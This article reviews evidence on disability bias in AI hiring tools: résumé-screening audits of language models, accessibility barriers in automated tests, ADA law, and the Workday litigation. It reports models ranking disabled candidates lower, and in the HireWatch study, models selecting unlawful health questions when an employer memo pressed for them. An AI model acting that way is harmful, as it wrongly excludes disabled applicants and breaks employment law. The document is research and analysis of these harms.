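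Recorded interviews have advantages for some disabled people. Participants in both studies liked being able to do them at home, in a place already set up for their needs. Some of CDT's participants also valued the time to prepare each answer, and one noted that recorded interviews suit people who work irregular shifts. But some participants found it hard to talk to a screen with nobody responding.

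### Asking for an accommodation

Accommodations could remove many of these barriers, but only if applicants can find out how to request them. Most of CDT's participants saw no options for accommodations or assumed there were none, and those who looked for information could not find any. This information may be easier to find on employers' own application pages than on practice websites.

An applicant who requests captions or a screen reader version also effectively discloses a disability before any job offer. Applicants who don't ask may, in the words of one of CDT's participants, "bomb that part of the test". Another participant gave most of their attention to not revealing a disability rather than to the questions. Shock and Silverman cite earlier AFB research in which some people waited until they had the job before asking for accommodations, because they feared a refusal or a bad reaction.

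Security measures can make it hard for disabled applicants to apply without another person's help. A blind person in Shock and Silverman's survey took an English-speaking test that sternly warned against having other applications open, so they closed their screen reader and hired a friend to click the buttons. Another candidate had to submit a video showing a 270-degree view of their face before an interview. They can't hold a phone or turn their head to the right, so a caregiver had to help. Someone without a caregiver might have had to give up, even if the job didn't require either ability.

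The complaint against Intuit and the interview vendor HireVue concerns D. K., a Deaf Pawnee woman who asked for an accommodation. She worked for Intuit in seasonal roles from 2019. By her account, software that checked whether employees followed call scripts could not recognize her speech accurately, and Intuit moved her to work that didn't involve phone calls. She later joined the company's accessibility team and warned that HireVue's platform was difficult for deaf applicants.

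In spring 2024 she applied for a manager position, which required a HireVue video interview. She asked for human captioning, but she says Intuit did not provide it and told her the platform had built-in subtitles. Some of the audio had none, so she relied on her browser's automatic captions, which were full of errors. Intuit rejected her, and the feedback included advice to give "concise and direct answers" and to "practice active listening", according to Public Justice's *Complaint Filed Against Intuit and HireVue Over Biased AI Hiring Technology* (2025).

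The ACLU, Public Justice and two other organizations filed the complaint with the EEOC and the Colorado Civil Rights Division on March 19, 2025. They allege discrimination based on both disability and race, because speech recognition tends to work worse for deaf people and may also work worse for Indigenous speakers of English. Both companies deny the allegations. HireVue's chief executive told HR Dive that the complaint was "entirely without merit" and that Intuit "did not use a HireVue AI-based assessment". Intuit said it provides reasonable accommodations to all candidates. Neither agency appears to have announced a decision.

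HireVue's denial affects only part of the case. The complainants argue that software transcribed D. K.'s speech badly, which lowered her score. That argument is much weaker if nobody used an AI assessment. According to the employment lawyer Brenner, the complaint attributes the feedback to AI, but in that case it may have come from a person. The missing captions, however, would have made the questions hard to follow whether software or a manager judged her answers. A manager who watched the recording without knowing that captions were missing could easily have mistaken a misunderstood question for poor listening.

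### Results from a company that sells tests

The most substantial evidence that automated tests can treat disabled applicants fairly comes from pymetrics, the vendor of hiring games. In 2023, four researchers published results for about 400,000 real candidates for 60 jobs at 26 employers. They calculated ratios of selection rates, as under the four-fifths rule, and averaged them across jobs with weights for the minority group. The average ratio was 0.93 for Black candidates and 0.97 for Hispanic candidates, both compared with white candidates, and 0.98 for women compared with men.

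They found similar results when they compared candidates who had chosen an accommodation for color blindness, dyslexia or ADHD with everyone else. The researchers concluded that the company's methods for reducing bias were effective. For these three conditions, the study improves on CDT's because it covers far more people and the candidates were applying for actual jobs. It also suggests that built-in accommodations can work, at least when a simple change to a game removes the barrier, as changing the colors may for a color-blind player.

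*Cognitive Science as a New People Science for the Future of Work* (Polli, Kassir and colleagues, 2021) lists all four researchers as pymetrics staff, including the company's founder and chief executive, so they had an interest in the result. The figures may still be right, and an independent team with access to the same data could check them.

The comparison also has no separate results for most disabilities, including blindness, deafness, autism, motor impairments, chronic illnesses and mental health conditions. Candidates with dyslexia or ADHD who did not choose an accommodation would have been in the comparison group, so the true gap could be smaller or larger than the reported one, as it could when applicants don't disclose a disability. An average across 60 jobs can also hide a bad result for one of them.

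Vendors have usually paid more attention to other groups than to disabled applicants. *What does it mean to solve the problem of discrimination in hiring?* reports that pymetrics checked its games for differences by age, gender and ethnicity. Pymetrics found none by ethnicity, but scores on some tasks differed by age and gender. The paper describes no equivalent check for disability. Scherer, one of the researchers on CDT's study, told Law360 that vendors "tend to completely ignore the impacts on disability" compared with race, gender, ethnicity and age.

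The pymetrics results and CDT's are compatible because they mostly concern different people. A dyslexic candidate may do as well as anyone else with an accommodation built into the game, but a blind candidate whose screen reader can't read the game may never get a score to compare.

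## Do language models disadvantage applicants who mention a disability?

Employers increasingly use LLMs to filter résumés, because the models can read a whole résumé, compare it with a job description and rank it against others. Most of the evidence on how résumé filters treat disability comes from experiments in which researchers add or change a mention of a disability and check whether the model's choice changes. The mention might appear in an award, a volunteer role or the answer to a question on the application form.

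### Résumé audits and human employers

A résumé audit compares the treatment of matched résumés that differ in a marker of identity. In a 2004 experiment, Bertrand and Mullainathan answered job advertisements in Boston and Chicago with made-up résumés. Some had names more common among white Americans, such as Emily and Greg, and others had names more common among Black Americans, such as Lakisha and Jamal. Résumés with white-sounding names received 50% more callbacks. Nothing else differed systematically between the résumés, so employers must have been reacting to the names.

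Names don't signal a disability, so the applicant has to mention it. In *The Disability Employment Puzzle*, Ameri, Schur and colleagues (2018) used cover letters to do this. They applied for 6,016 accounting jobs as fictional men, a third of whom disclosed a spinal cord injury and a third Asperger's syndrome. Every letter said that the applicant volunteered for a disability organization, but only the disabled applicants added that they had the condition themselves and that it didn't interfere with their work. The comparison therefore separates employers' reaction to a disability from their reaction to the volunteering.

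According to the 2015 working paper, employers showed interest in 4.87% of the applications that disclosed a disability and 6.58% of the others, which is the 26% shortfall mentioned earlier. The shortfall was about the same for both disabilities. The gap was 2.57 percentage points for certified accountants with six years of experience but only 0.86 points for recent graduates. For invitations to interview alone, the shortfall was 11% and could have been due to chance.

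The true effect of disclosure may be larger, because some employers probably never read the cover letters. An experiment in Belgium, cited by Ameri and colleagues, found 47% fewer positive responses to applicants who were blind, deaf or autistic.

### GPT-4 and the stronger résumé

*Identifying and Improving Disability Bias in GPT-Based Resume Screening* (Glazko, Mohammed and colleagues, 2024) was the first résumé audit of an LLM for disability bias and is now mainly of historical interest. The audit started with the résumé of one of the researchers, a disabled graduate student in computer science, and a real advertisement for a student researcher at a software company. The student had already passed the recruiter's first screen for that job.

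They then made six longer versions, each with four extra items: a finalist place for a leadership award, a $2,000 scholarship, a panel appearance and membership of a student organization. In each version, the items named one of five disabilities or just "disability". Each version was otherwise identical to the original, so a sensible recruiter would rank it higher for the added honors. They had GPT-4 compare each version with the original ten times, using prompts adapted from online advice for recruiters.

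| Disability named in the longer résumé | Ranked first by GPT-4 | Ranked first by GPT-4 with disability justice instructions |
|---|---|---|
| "Disability" | 5 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Blind | 5 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
| Depression | 2 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| Cerebral palsy | 2 of 10 | 5 of 10 |
| Deaf | 1 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Autism | 0 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| Total | 15 of 60 | 37 of 60 |

(The paper's text gives the totals as 15 and 37 of 70, but its own table shows 60 trials. The text may include ten comparisons of identical résumés.)

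GPT-4 was not very reliable even when no disability was mentioned. Given two copies of the same résumé, it declared a tie seven times and picked a winner three times. The five out of ten for blindness and for "disability" could easily be the same kind of noise. The results for autism and deafness are much harder to explain that way.

Sixty trials are also less evidence than they seem, because they repeat six comparisons that involve one person's résumé and one job. The repetitions show how consistently GPT-4 ranked this student's résumé with autism-related honors below the same résumé without them, but not whether it would have treated an autistic accountant the same way. Glazko and colleagues acknowledge that their study wasn't large and call for tests with hundreds of trials per disability across several models.

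GPT-4's explanations suggest reasons for the lower rankings. It used the abbreviation DEI (diversity, equity and inclusion) 290 times when discussing the longer résumés and 113 times when discussing the original, but only one of the four extra items was listed as DEI service. It described the candidate with cerebral palsy as having a narrow research focus on "AI for cerebral palsy", although the research was the same in every version. It said the autistic candidate showed "less emphasis on leadership roles", despite the additional leadership award.

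These comments suggest that GPT-4 may have penalized advocacy more than disability. The original résumé left out the four items, so the experiment can't separate the two as Ameri and colleagues' cover letters did. But advocacy can't be the whole explanation, because the items were nearly the same for blindness and autism, yet the résumé mentioning blindness ranked first five times and the one mentioning autism never did. Glazko and colleagues also checked that GPT-4 did not penalize extra awards unrelated to disability. Either way, an applicant must leave out a real achievement or risk a lower rank. Some of the researchers had been told to leave such items off their own résumés.

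For the last column of the table, the researchers used an OpenAI tool for customizing GPT-4 without programming. They instructed it to avoid ableist bias, follow the principles of disability justice and support diversity. The paper calls this training, but it consisted of written instructions that any employer could copy. The instructions helped the Deaf candidate greatly but did nothing for the one with depression. They removed the overall preference for the weaker résumé, but the model still often failed to pick the stronger one. Its total of 37 out of 60 is only slightly better than the 30 expected by chance.

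### Answering the disability question

Some employers ask about disability on a form separate from the résumé. In *The Impact of Disability Disclosure on Fairness and Bias in LLM-Driven Candidate Selection*, Kamruzzaman and Kim (2025) tested what happens if an LLM sees the answer. They gave models three candidates with the same name, gender and race, and said that their qualifications, education and experience were similar. One candidate had answered "yes" to the disability question, one "no" and one "I do not want to answer". Each model had to select one for a job such as cashier, software developer or paralegal.

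The experiment produced about 102,000 samples from five small models: GPT-4o-mini and versions of Gemma, Llama, Mistral and Qwen. All five chose the candidate without a disability most often, and no occupation had a balanced result. Llama and Mistral chose the candidate who declined to answer more often than the one with a disability, but GPT-4o-mini did the opposite. An applicant with a disability who doesn't know which model an employer uses therefore can't tell whether disclosing it or declining to answer would do less harm.

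When asked for a reason, Mistral wrote that one candidate's "no" suggested he had "built a career without needing accommodations" and might be more confident. The form contained no information about his need for accommodations or his confidence. Further experiments compared disabled candidates with each other. Most models preferred women to men, whether or not the profiles mentioned disability. The effect on racial preferences varied. Gemma selected Hispanic candidates most often when disability wasn't mentioned and white candidates most often when everyone was disabled.

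An employer could avoid this problem by not giving the model the answers. The size of the effect is also uncertain, because the candidates were identical except for one answer and the model had to pick one. If a model would score one candidate 80.1 out of 100 and another 80.0, it might pick the first every time when forced to choose, but a difference of 0.1 would almost never matter among real applicants with different careers.

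Chen and Xiao (2026), in *Beyond the Name*, showed that forcing a model to choose between résumés can give badly misleading results. They wrote 620 versions of 20 résumés for professional jobs in Sydney, varying only a section on activities and interests that hinted at an Anglo, First Nations, Chinese, Indian or Vietnamese background. When nine open-weight models had to choose between two versions, the results implied a selection-rate ratio of 0.39 relative to Anglo candidates, which would fall far short of the four-fifths rule. But the models were mostly picking whichever résumé came first. When the researchers allowed ties, seven of the nine models chose a tie at least 94% of the time. When the models scored each résumé separately, the common effect of ethnicity was less than 0.13 points out of 100.

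Chen and Xiao did not test disability, so the disclosure results may still reflect a real preference. Kamruzzaman and Kim also showed the candidates in random order, which should cancel out any advantage of coming first. Their experiment is reasonable evidence of the direction of the bias in these five models, but not of how many disabled applicants would lose a job because of it.

The same criticism applies less to Glazko and colleagues' study. GPT-4 could declare a tie, and usually did for identical résumés, but it never did when one résumé mentioned a disability. The models in Chen and Xiao's study also tended to favor a résumé with an extra section over one without. If GPT-4 had the same tendency, the extra section would have helped the disabled candidates.

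### How large is the penalty?

In the largest disability audit found for this report, the candidates also differed in education, grades, skills and experience. Wang, Shen and Thaler (2026), in *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring Decisions*, generated 100 candidates for each of 177 US occupations. Each résumé came in eight versions, covering every combination of male or female, Black or white, and disabled or not, with all three stated in a standard block of text. Each of 29 models then chose between two candidates 70,800 times, in random order.

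Because the candidates differed in many ways at once, the researchers used a regression to separate the effects:

log(chance of choosing A ÷ chance of choosing B) = effects of differences in gender, race and disability + effects of differences in qualifications + effect of order

For the 20 models that had been through alignment (later training that adapts a model to human instructions and preferences), the effect of disability was −0.066. If two candidates were otherwise identical, a typical model would choose the disabled one about 48 times out of 100 and the other 52 times. The ratio of these rates is 0.94, a penalty of 6%. Half a year of extra education or less than seven weeks of extra work experience would make up for it.

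Wang, Shen and Thaler compared the models with human employers, mostly using an earlier analysis of 169 experiments in several countries:

| Comparison | Positive responses from human employers | Selections by aligned models |
|---|---|---|
| Women compared with men | 4% more | 13% more |
| Black compared with white candidates | 32% fewer | 9% more |
| Disabled compared with non-disabled candidates | 41% fewer | 6% fewer |

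On these figures, a disabled applicant would be better off with an average LLM than with an average human recruiter, but the comparison is rough. The models had to pick one of two candidates, while human employers in such experiments can respond to everyone or to no one. The models were given only the statement that a candidate "reports a disability", whereas employers usually read about a particular condition. A model might treat autism and blindness very differently, as GPT-4 did. Results also varied between models, and some slightly favored disabled candidates.

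Some applicants faced a larger penalty than the average. In the regression, disabled candidates with work experience were selected about 7% less often than similar non-disabled candidates, and those with no work experience about 11% less often. This difference matters because disabled people are less likely to have had a job. The penalty was also larger in occupations that employ more disabled people, which is the opposite of what one would expect if the models had learned from examples of disabled people succeeding in those jobs.

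A small penalty can still cause a lot of harm if many employers use similar models. An applicant rejected by one prejudiced manager can apply elsewhere, but an applicant rejected by software may face the same software at the next ten companies. Wang, Shen and Thaler make this point about all the differences they found, although the variation between models makes it less certain for disability than for gender.

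### The effect of alignment

Ten of the aligned models had a counterpart that had only been through the first stage of training. A comparison of these pairs found that alignment increased the disability penalty by 152% and the advantage for women and Black candidates about fivefold.

Models without alignment barely responded to anything on the résumé, including qualifications. Alignment increased the weight they gave to disability by 152%, but it increased the weight they gave to qualifications more, by 235% to 352%. The disability penalty grew in absolute terms but shrank relative to education, from the equivalent of about 1.6 years of education before alignment to about 0.9 years afterward in the same models.

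It is harder to explain why alignment helped women and Black candidates but not disabled ones. Wang, Shen and Thaler looked for an answer in the training data of Olmo 3, the only model family in the study whose data is fully public. In the safety portion of its alignment data, 4.6% of examples mentioned disability, compared with 5.8% for gender and 5.1% for race. The difference was greater among examples that argued for a group's equal standing, with 34% fewer for disability than for gender and 40% fewer than for race.

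This fits the broader neglect of disability in fairness research, but it is a correlation in one family of models. Nobody has added the missing examples and retrained a model to see whether the penalty disappears. Wang, Shen and Thaler also suggest a conceptual reason for the penalty. A model can learn a simple rule that race and gender should not affect a decision, but disability sometimes should, because an employer may have to provide an accommodation. A model that learns to associate disability with accommodations might treat them as a cost.

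### Conversations about disabled candidates

*ABLEIST*, the study of hiring conversations mentioned earlier, examines what models write about candidates. Six models, including GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 and Gemini 2.5, wrote 2,820 dialogues, each between two managers discussing a candidate for a job as a schoolteacher or software developer. The candidates were blind or autistic or had cerebral palsy, and some profiles also gave a gender, nationality or caste.

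The researchers defined eight kinds of harm and used an LLM to label them in the dialogues. Five are specific to disability, such as infantilization (treating a disabled person as less competent or independent) and technoableism (presenting technology as a way to fix a disability). The other three can affect any marginalized group: inspiration porn, tokenism (valuing someone mainly for the sake of diversity) and superhumanization (attributing extraordinary abilities to someone because of their identity). At least one harm appeared in 99.7% of the dialogues about disabled candidates and in 43.3% of those about a candidate with no stated identity.

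Some of the dialogues are plainly prejudiced. In one written by Llama, a manager asks how a blind woman will "manage a classroom and interact with students". Others flatter the candidate with a stereotype, as when a manager in one of Gemini's dialogues hopes that an autistic developer might be "someone who writes bug-free code".

But the prompt's design pushes the figure of 99.7% upward. The researchers wrote it to emphasize the candidate's identity, and it gave little information besides age and experience. A model asked to write a conversation about a blind applicant with so few other details will probably write about blindness. In a real résumé, the disability may take up only a line or two. The four items in Glazko and colleagues' study made up less than 7% of the text.

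The definitions are also broad. *ABLEIST* gives "with the right tools, they can be just as productive as anyone else" as an example of technoableism. It counts offering assistive technology and an assistant as "ability saviorism" if the candidate hasn't asked for help. A manager conscientiously planning an accommodation could say something very similar, though disabled people may well find both remarks patronizing, and four experts with experience of disability helped refine the definitions. All five disability-specific labels applied to nearly every dialogue once a disability was named, so they can't be used to distinguish a hostile conversation from a clumsy but supportive one.

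Counting a dialogue as harmful if any of eight labels applies also makes a high total more likely. If each label were wrongly applied 7% of the time, independently of the others, 44% of harmless dialogues would get at least one label. That is close to the 43.3% counted as harmful for candidates with no stated identity, although some of those 60 dialogues may contain real insults. The three people who labeled dialogues by hand had trouble agreeing at first, but their agreement rose from 0.37 to 0.71 over three rounds of practice, on a scale where 1 is perfect.

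Four moderation tools flagged none of the dialogues. Perspective never gave a score above 0.3, the researchers' threshold for flagging. This is consistent with the earlier finding that such filters miss ableism when it contains no slurs. But the labels are broad, so the result doesn't mean that the tools missed serious harm in 99.7% of cases.

### Caste and gender

*ABLEIST* is unusual in testing caste, a system of inherited social ranks in South Asia. India has banned caste discrimination, but it remains common in hiring. The researchers compared Brahmins, a caste historically associated with positions of authority, with Dalits, whom the system confined to stigmatized work. The comparison used the labels for inspiration porn, superhumanization and tokenism because the disability-specific labels were already at their maximum.

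These three harms increased by 10–51% when the researchers also gave a disabled candidate a marginalized gender or caste, but by only 6% when they added a dominant identity, such as man or Brahmin. Disabled Dalit candidates faced more tokenism than disabled Brahmins, and disabled transgender candidates faced more than disabled men. In one dialogue generated by GPT-4.1, a manager praised the diversity that a transgender Dalit candidate with cerebral palsy would bring, then worried about resistance from parents.

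More of this talk doesn't necessarily mean more rejections. A manager who wants to hire someone for the sake of diversity may be demeaning them and still offer them the job. *ABLEIST* measured what the managers said but did not test whether the harms predicted their decisions. The labels that applied to almost everyone could hardly have predicted those decisions, because they barely distinguished one candidate from another.

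The audits of decisions give little support to the idea that disadvantages multiply. Wang, Shen and Thaler found no significant extra penalty for candidates who were both disabled and Black, or both disabled and female, beyond the sum of the separate effects. They did not test caste, but *Can AI Judge You?* (2026), a November audit of four recent open-weight models, did, using Indian surnames. On average, the models showed little or no bias when given a clear job description to match candidates against, although one, Nemotron 3 Ultra, produced 29 significant differences between groups.

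### Choosing unlawful interview questions

Employers also use LLMs to prepare for interviews. Even when a model isn't judging applicants, it can put a disabled applicant at risk by suggesting unlawful questions. US law bars most questions about disability before a job offer. In *HireWatch*, Nghiem, Kostylew and Kolt (2026) tested whether models follow this rule and similar ones. In November they reported results for 18 models, each told to pick 25 interview questions from a bank of 200. Fifty of the 200 were unlawful, so a random selection would be 25% unlawful on average.

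When the models saw only a job description, at most 6.6% of the questions any of them picked were unlawful. The researchers then added a memo from the employer. In one version, a manager asked the model to look into candidates' home situations and health. In another, an insurer required that candidates have no pre-existing conditions. Gemini 2.5 Pro's share of unlawful questions rose from zero with the job description alone to 63.4% with a memo about company policy.

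Under pressure, models picked each disability or genetic question about three times as often as each question about race or color. One likely reason is that some disability questions sound helpful. "Do you need reasonable accommodation to perform this job?" was among the unlawful questions that models picked most often. A less experienced interviewer might ask it too, but hardly anyone thinks it is polite to ask applicants about their race.

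The memos may also explain much of the difference. At least two of them directed the model's attention to health, and an insurer's concern about medical conditions gives a model no reason to ask about color. The question bank also contained only three questions about race or color, compared with 21 about disability or genetics. The result shows that pressure to find out about applicants' health leads many models to break the law, but it is weaker evidence that models are generally less likely to follow disability law than race law.

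Newer models from the same company were often much better. Under the insurance memo, the unlawful share for OpenAI's models fell as follows:

| Model | Unlawful questions |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 41.7% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 28.6% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 2.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.6% |

The trend was similar for models from Anthropic and Mistral, but not for those from Google, whose most compliant model was the older Gemini 2.5 Flash. Nghiem and colleagues also gave the task to people who work in human resources. Their unlawful share rose from 1.2% without pressure to 11.6% under the policy memo, a lower share than half of the models had. A reminder that named the relevant laws lowered it to 1.9%. The same reminder reduced Gemini 2.5 Pro's average under the four memos from 36.9% to 1.2%, so an employer can prevent most of these violations with a paragraph of instructions, though one that demands medical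 information may be unwilling to add it.

### Newer models

Race and gender bias have also changed as models have improved. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, gave 14 models 24,024 pairs of matched profiles with Black-sounding and white-sounding names. The models assessed each profile separately and answered "yes" or "no" to offering a phone screen. GPT-3.5, from 2023, answered "yes" 2.12 percentage points more often for profiles with white-sounding names. Every model released from 2024 onward showed either no clear gap or a gap of up to 3.01 points in favor of Black-sounding names. The pattern for gender was similar, with most of the newer models favoring women. GPT-5.4-mini, one of the newest, showed no clear gap by race or gender.

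Gao and colleagues did not test disability, and their results can't be assumed to apply to it. Wang, Shen and Thaler also found that recent models favored women and Black candidates, but the same models on average penalized disabled candidates. A company that tested its hiring software only for race and gender could therefore conclude that the software was not biased against disadvantaged groups, or even that it overcorrected in their favor.

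Some hiring software converts each résumé and the job description into lists of numbers and ranks applicants by how similar the lists are, without asking a chatbot for a decision. A sentence about disability could lower an applicant's rank because the job description contains nothing like it. In August, Yashwant, Dubey and colleagues (2026) included a disability signal in a test of such a system, described in *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking Systems*. Changes in scores and in who made the shortlist stayed within the researchers' tolerances for every group. Most of the team work for the staffing company ManpowerGroup, and they present the sample of 100 artificial candidates as an illustration of their method, so the result is weak evidence about the systems employers use.

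No disability audit of hiring decisions appears to cover the current leading models. Wang, Shen and Thaler tested nothing newer than GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which their makers have since replaced, and none of Anthropic's models. *HireWatch* includes the more recent GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7, but only for choosing questions. The disability penalty may have shrunk, given the improvement in those two models and the disappearance of the old racial gap, though the finding that alignment made the penalty worse is a reason for doubt. Repeating the test would be fairly easy, since the résumés are artificial and a model can compare thousands of them without any employer's cooperation.

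## What does the law require of hiring tools?

The ADA is older than AI hiring tools but covers them because it regulates how a selection method affects applicants, whether a person or a program applies it. Its employment rules apply to employers with at least 15 employees.

### A timed game under the ADA

Suppose an insurance company is hiring people to check claims for errors. Applicants play a game, sold as a test of attention, in which they have 1.5 seconds to click the right shape. They must succeed in 30 of 40 rounds to pass. One applicant has a hand tremor. She recognizes the right shape 38 times but clicks too late on 14 of them, so she scores 24 and the software rejects her. She has done the same job elsewhere for six years, using mouse software that filters out the shaking.

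To bring a claim, she first has to show that she has a disability and is qualified. A tremor that makes it much harder to write or use a mouse would normally count as a disability. She is qualified if she can do the job's essential tasks with or without a reasonable accommodation, and her six years of experience are good evidence that she can.

Next, she has to show that the game screened her out. The ADA restricts criteria that screen out "an individual with a disability or a class of individuals with disabilities", so one person's experience can be enough. If she scored 38 with three seconds per round, that would be strong evidence that the tremor caused her to fail. She doesn't have to prove that the company intended to exclude her or that other disabled applicants failed, so the company could satisfy the four-fifths rule and still lose.

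The company can defend the game by showing that it is job-related and consistent with business necessity. It has to justify how it used the game, including the time limit and the pass mark. Checking claims requires attention, but it probably doesn't require clicking within 1.5 seconds. A company hiring people to stop a machine in an emergency would have a better case for the time limit. Even then, the defense fails if a reasonable accommodation would let the applicant meet the standard.

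Another ADA rule covers tests taken by people whose disabilities impair their sensory, manual or speaking skills. The results must reflect what the test is meant to measure, not the impaired skill, unless that skill is what the test is for. A company would break this rule if it gave an applicant whose disability makes her hands unsteady an attention test that mostly measures hand steadiness, and refused her an accessible version.

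The company must also provide reasonable accommodations, such as more time or a sample of real claims to check, unless doing so would cause it significant difficulty or expense. This duty covers limitations the employer knows about, so applicants usually have to ask. The applicant may not realize that she needs more time until the game has started. Under the EEOC's interpretation of its rules, applicants in that position are expected to tell the employer once they find out, but she may have nobody to tell during an automated game. If she never asked for an accommodation, her claim that the company failed to provide one is weaker than her claim that the game screened her out.

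### When a test becomes a medical examination

Employers may not give medical examinations before making a conditional job offer. The EEOC defines these as procedures or tests that seek information about a person's impairments or health. The factors in its guidance include whether a test is designed to reveal an impairment and whether a health professional interprets the results. A game that only counts correct clicks is probably not a medical examination, but it might become one if the software analyzed the pointer's shaking to estimate whether the applicant had a neurological condition.

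In *Karraker v. Rent-A-Center* (2005), a federal appeals court ruled that a personality inventory used to decide promotions was a medical examination because it was designed at least partly to reveal mental illness. The company had said it used the inventory only to measure personality traits. The court's reasoning supports the ACLU's argument that a hiring test resembling a diagnostic test for autism is unlawful before a job offer. An employer could reply that its test was designed for work and that nobody can diagnose anything from the score.

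Under any of these rules, applicants generally have to file a charge with the EEOC within 180 days, or 300 in states with an agency that enforces a similar law. An applicant who receives only a standard rejection email may not learn in time that a game was the reason.

### What New York City's audits leave out

New York City has enforced Local Law 144, the best-known American law on auditing hiring software, since July 2023. An employer may use a covered tool only if an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year and the employer has published a summary of the results. For a tool that selects applicants, the auditor compares groups by the ratio of their selection rates, the same measure used in the four-fifths rule.

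The law requires these ratios for sex, race or ethnicity, and combinations of the two, but not for disability. If 2,000 people played the insurance company's game and 60% of every sex and racial group passed, every published ratio would be 1, even if ten applicants with tremors had all failed.

Adding disability to the ratios that Local Law 144 requires would help only a little, because employers generally can't ask applicants about disability before making an offer, and many of the groups would be tiny. An audit could instead check whether a hiring game works with assistive technology and whether applicants can get more time, but the law requires neither check. Employers must tell candidates how to request an accommodation or an alternative selection process, though the city's rules don't require employers to provide the alternative. The ADA still requires employers to accommodate applicants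 with disabilities.

The law also doesn't set a minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a poor result and keep using the tool unless another discrimination law forbids it. Penalties can reach $1,500 per violation per day (Mills, 2026, *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims*). But enforcement has been weak. In December 2025 the state comptroller reported that auditors had found at least 17 potential violations among 32 companies where the city had found one.

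### Can a software vendor be liable?

The leading American case on hiring tools is *Mobley v. Workday*. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with depression and anxiety, says he applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's software and never got one. One rejection arrived at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied. He alleges that the software relied on biased training data and on results from personality tests and pymetrics that disadvantaged people with mental health conditions.

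In *Mobley v. Workday* (July 2024), Judge Rita Lin rejected Workday's argument that the laws against employment discrimination didn't cover it as a software vendor. The ADA and the laws on race, sex and age discrimination define "employer" to include "any agent" of an employer. Lin reasoned that a vendor can be an agent if employers delegate to it a traditional function such as rejecting applicants, whether a person or software carries it out.

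Lin contrasted Workday with the maker of a spreadsheet. If an employer used a spreadsheet to sort applicants by birth date and remove everyone over 40, the spreadsheet company would not be liable, because its product would have no part in choosing whom to hire. Workday's software allegedly takes part in that choice by recommending some candidates and rejecting others. Lin also considered a vendor that secretly screened out graduates of historically Black colleges. The employer would not be liable for intentional discrimination because it wouldn't know about the screening, so if the law didn't cover the vendor, nobody would be liable for it.

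Judge Lin rejected Mobley's other theory, that Workday was an employment agency, because Mobley had found the jobs himself. Lin also dismissed his claims of intentional discrimination. His disparate impact claims, which concern the software's effects regardless of intent, could proceed for race, age and disability.

Lin had to assume that Mobley's factual allegations were true, so the ruling doesn't establish that the software rejected him or discriminated against anyone, and other courts don't have to follow it. Lin treated his many rejections as evidence, but their strength as evidence depends on how likely he was to get an offer each time. According to *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026), from Dayton's BIN 1340, the plaintiffs cite testimony that employers made over 27 million offers from more than 356 million Workday applications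 in 2024, or about one offer per 13 applications. At that rate, 100 independent applications would all fail about once in 2,700 times. If the jobs were competitive and his chance was only 2% each time, they would all fail 13% of the time. Neither calculation can distinguish an effect of his depression from an effect of his race or age.

### Who is in the certified group?

The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025) covers only claims under the Age Discrimination in Employment Act. The collective consists of people aged 40 and over who have applied for jobs through Workday's platform since September 24, 2020, and were "denied employment recommendations". The court has not certified a group of disabled applicants, though reports about the case sometimes give that impression.

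Under the order's definition of that phrase, Workday's AI must have scored, sorted, ranked or screened the application, and the result must not have been a recommendation to hire. Either the employer must also have received that result or Workday must have rejected the application automatically. The definition excludes anyone rejected only by criteria that the employer chose.

A 30-year-old with depression therefore can't join, and a 55-year-old with depression can join only to claim that the software disadvantaged older people. The order may have caused some of the confusion, because it mentions Mobley's disability claim in its opening and at one point describes the age law using words from the ADA.

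The certification was also preliminary. It let the plaintiffs notify other applicants that they could join, and more than 15,000 have. Disability claims can't use this procedure, so the plaintiffs have asked the court to certify separate classes, including one for disability. Workday opposed all the classes on November 10, 2026, and asked the judge to break up the age collective, according to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026). The hearing on both requests is set for March 9, 2027, so no disability class exists yet.

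Disabled applicants may find it harder than older applicants to sue as a group. The members of the age discrimination collective against Workday share the question of whether its system disadvantages people over 40, and statistics could answer it. Disabled applicants may not share such a question, because a personality test might disadvantage people with depression and have no effect on people with asthma. The ADA's protection for "an individual" helps someone who sues alone, but a class needs evidence that applies to all its members.

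### The June 2026 ruling

Jill Hughes, another plaintiff, says Workday's software discriminated against her because of her asthma and history of cancer. HR Dive reported that in March 2026 Lin dismissed an individual plaintiff's disability claim and gave the plaintiffs until March 27 to fix the complaint. In the new version, Hughes alleges that hiring software can infer illness from medical leave or from work patterns that suggest treatment and recovery.

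On June 22 Lin let Hughes's claim proceed. According to a podcast by the law firm Duane Morris, Workday had not disputed that the allegations were legally sufficient. It argued only that Hughes didn't have permission to add them, and Lin found that she did. The ruling therefore doesn't establish that penalizing a gap in employment violates the ADA, though the earlier example of a résumé filter and a year of cancer treatment shows why it's reasonable to argue that it does.

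The same ruling let claims under California's Fair Employment and Housing Act proceed for people who live and apply for jobs outside the state. The plaintiffs allege that Workday designed and ran its tools from its California headquarters, and Lin considered that a sufficient connection. Lin also held that an agent can be directly liable for its own conduct under California law, even if its customers are not, according to Maatman, Brown and Underwood in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion*. The California claims the plaintiffs asked to add concerned sex, race and age, but the reasoning could still help a disabled applicant who sued under the same law.

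Lin dismissed an Asian American plaintiff's race claim and a theory based on Workday's hiring of its own staff, because the plaintiffs had not received permission to add them.

### Workday's denial

Workday says the claims are false. A spokesperson told HR Dive that Workday's tools "don't make hiring decisions in California or anywhere else" and that customers control their own hiring. The company also says its technology considers only qualifications, not traits such as race, age or disability, and that it tests its products for harm to protected groups.

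That last point is a better defense against a claim of intentional discrimination than against a claim under the ADA's rule on screening out. The game in the earlier example measures only clicks, but it still rejects the applicant because of her tremor. Workday's claim that customers make the decisions matters more, because Workday's liability as an agent depends on whether those customers delegated part of the decision to its software.

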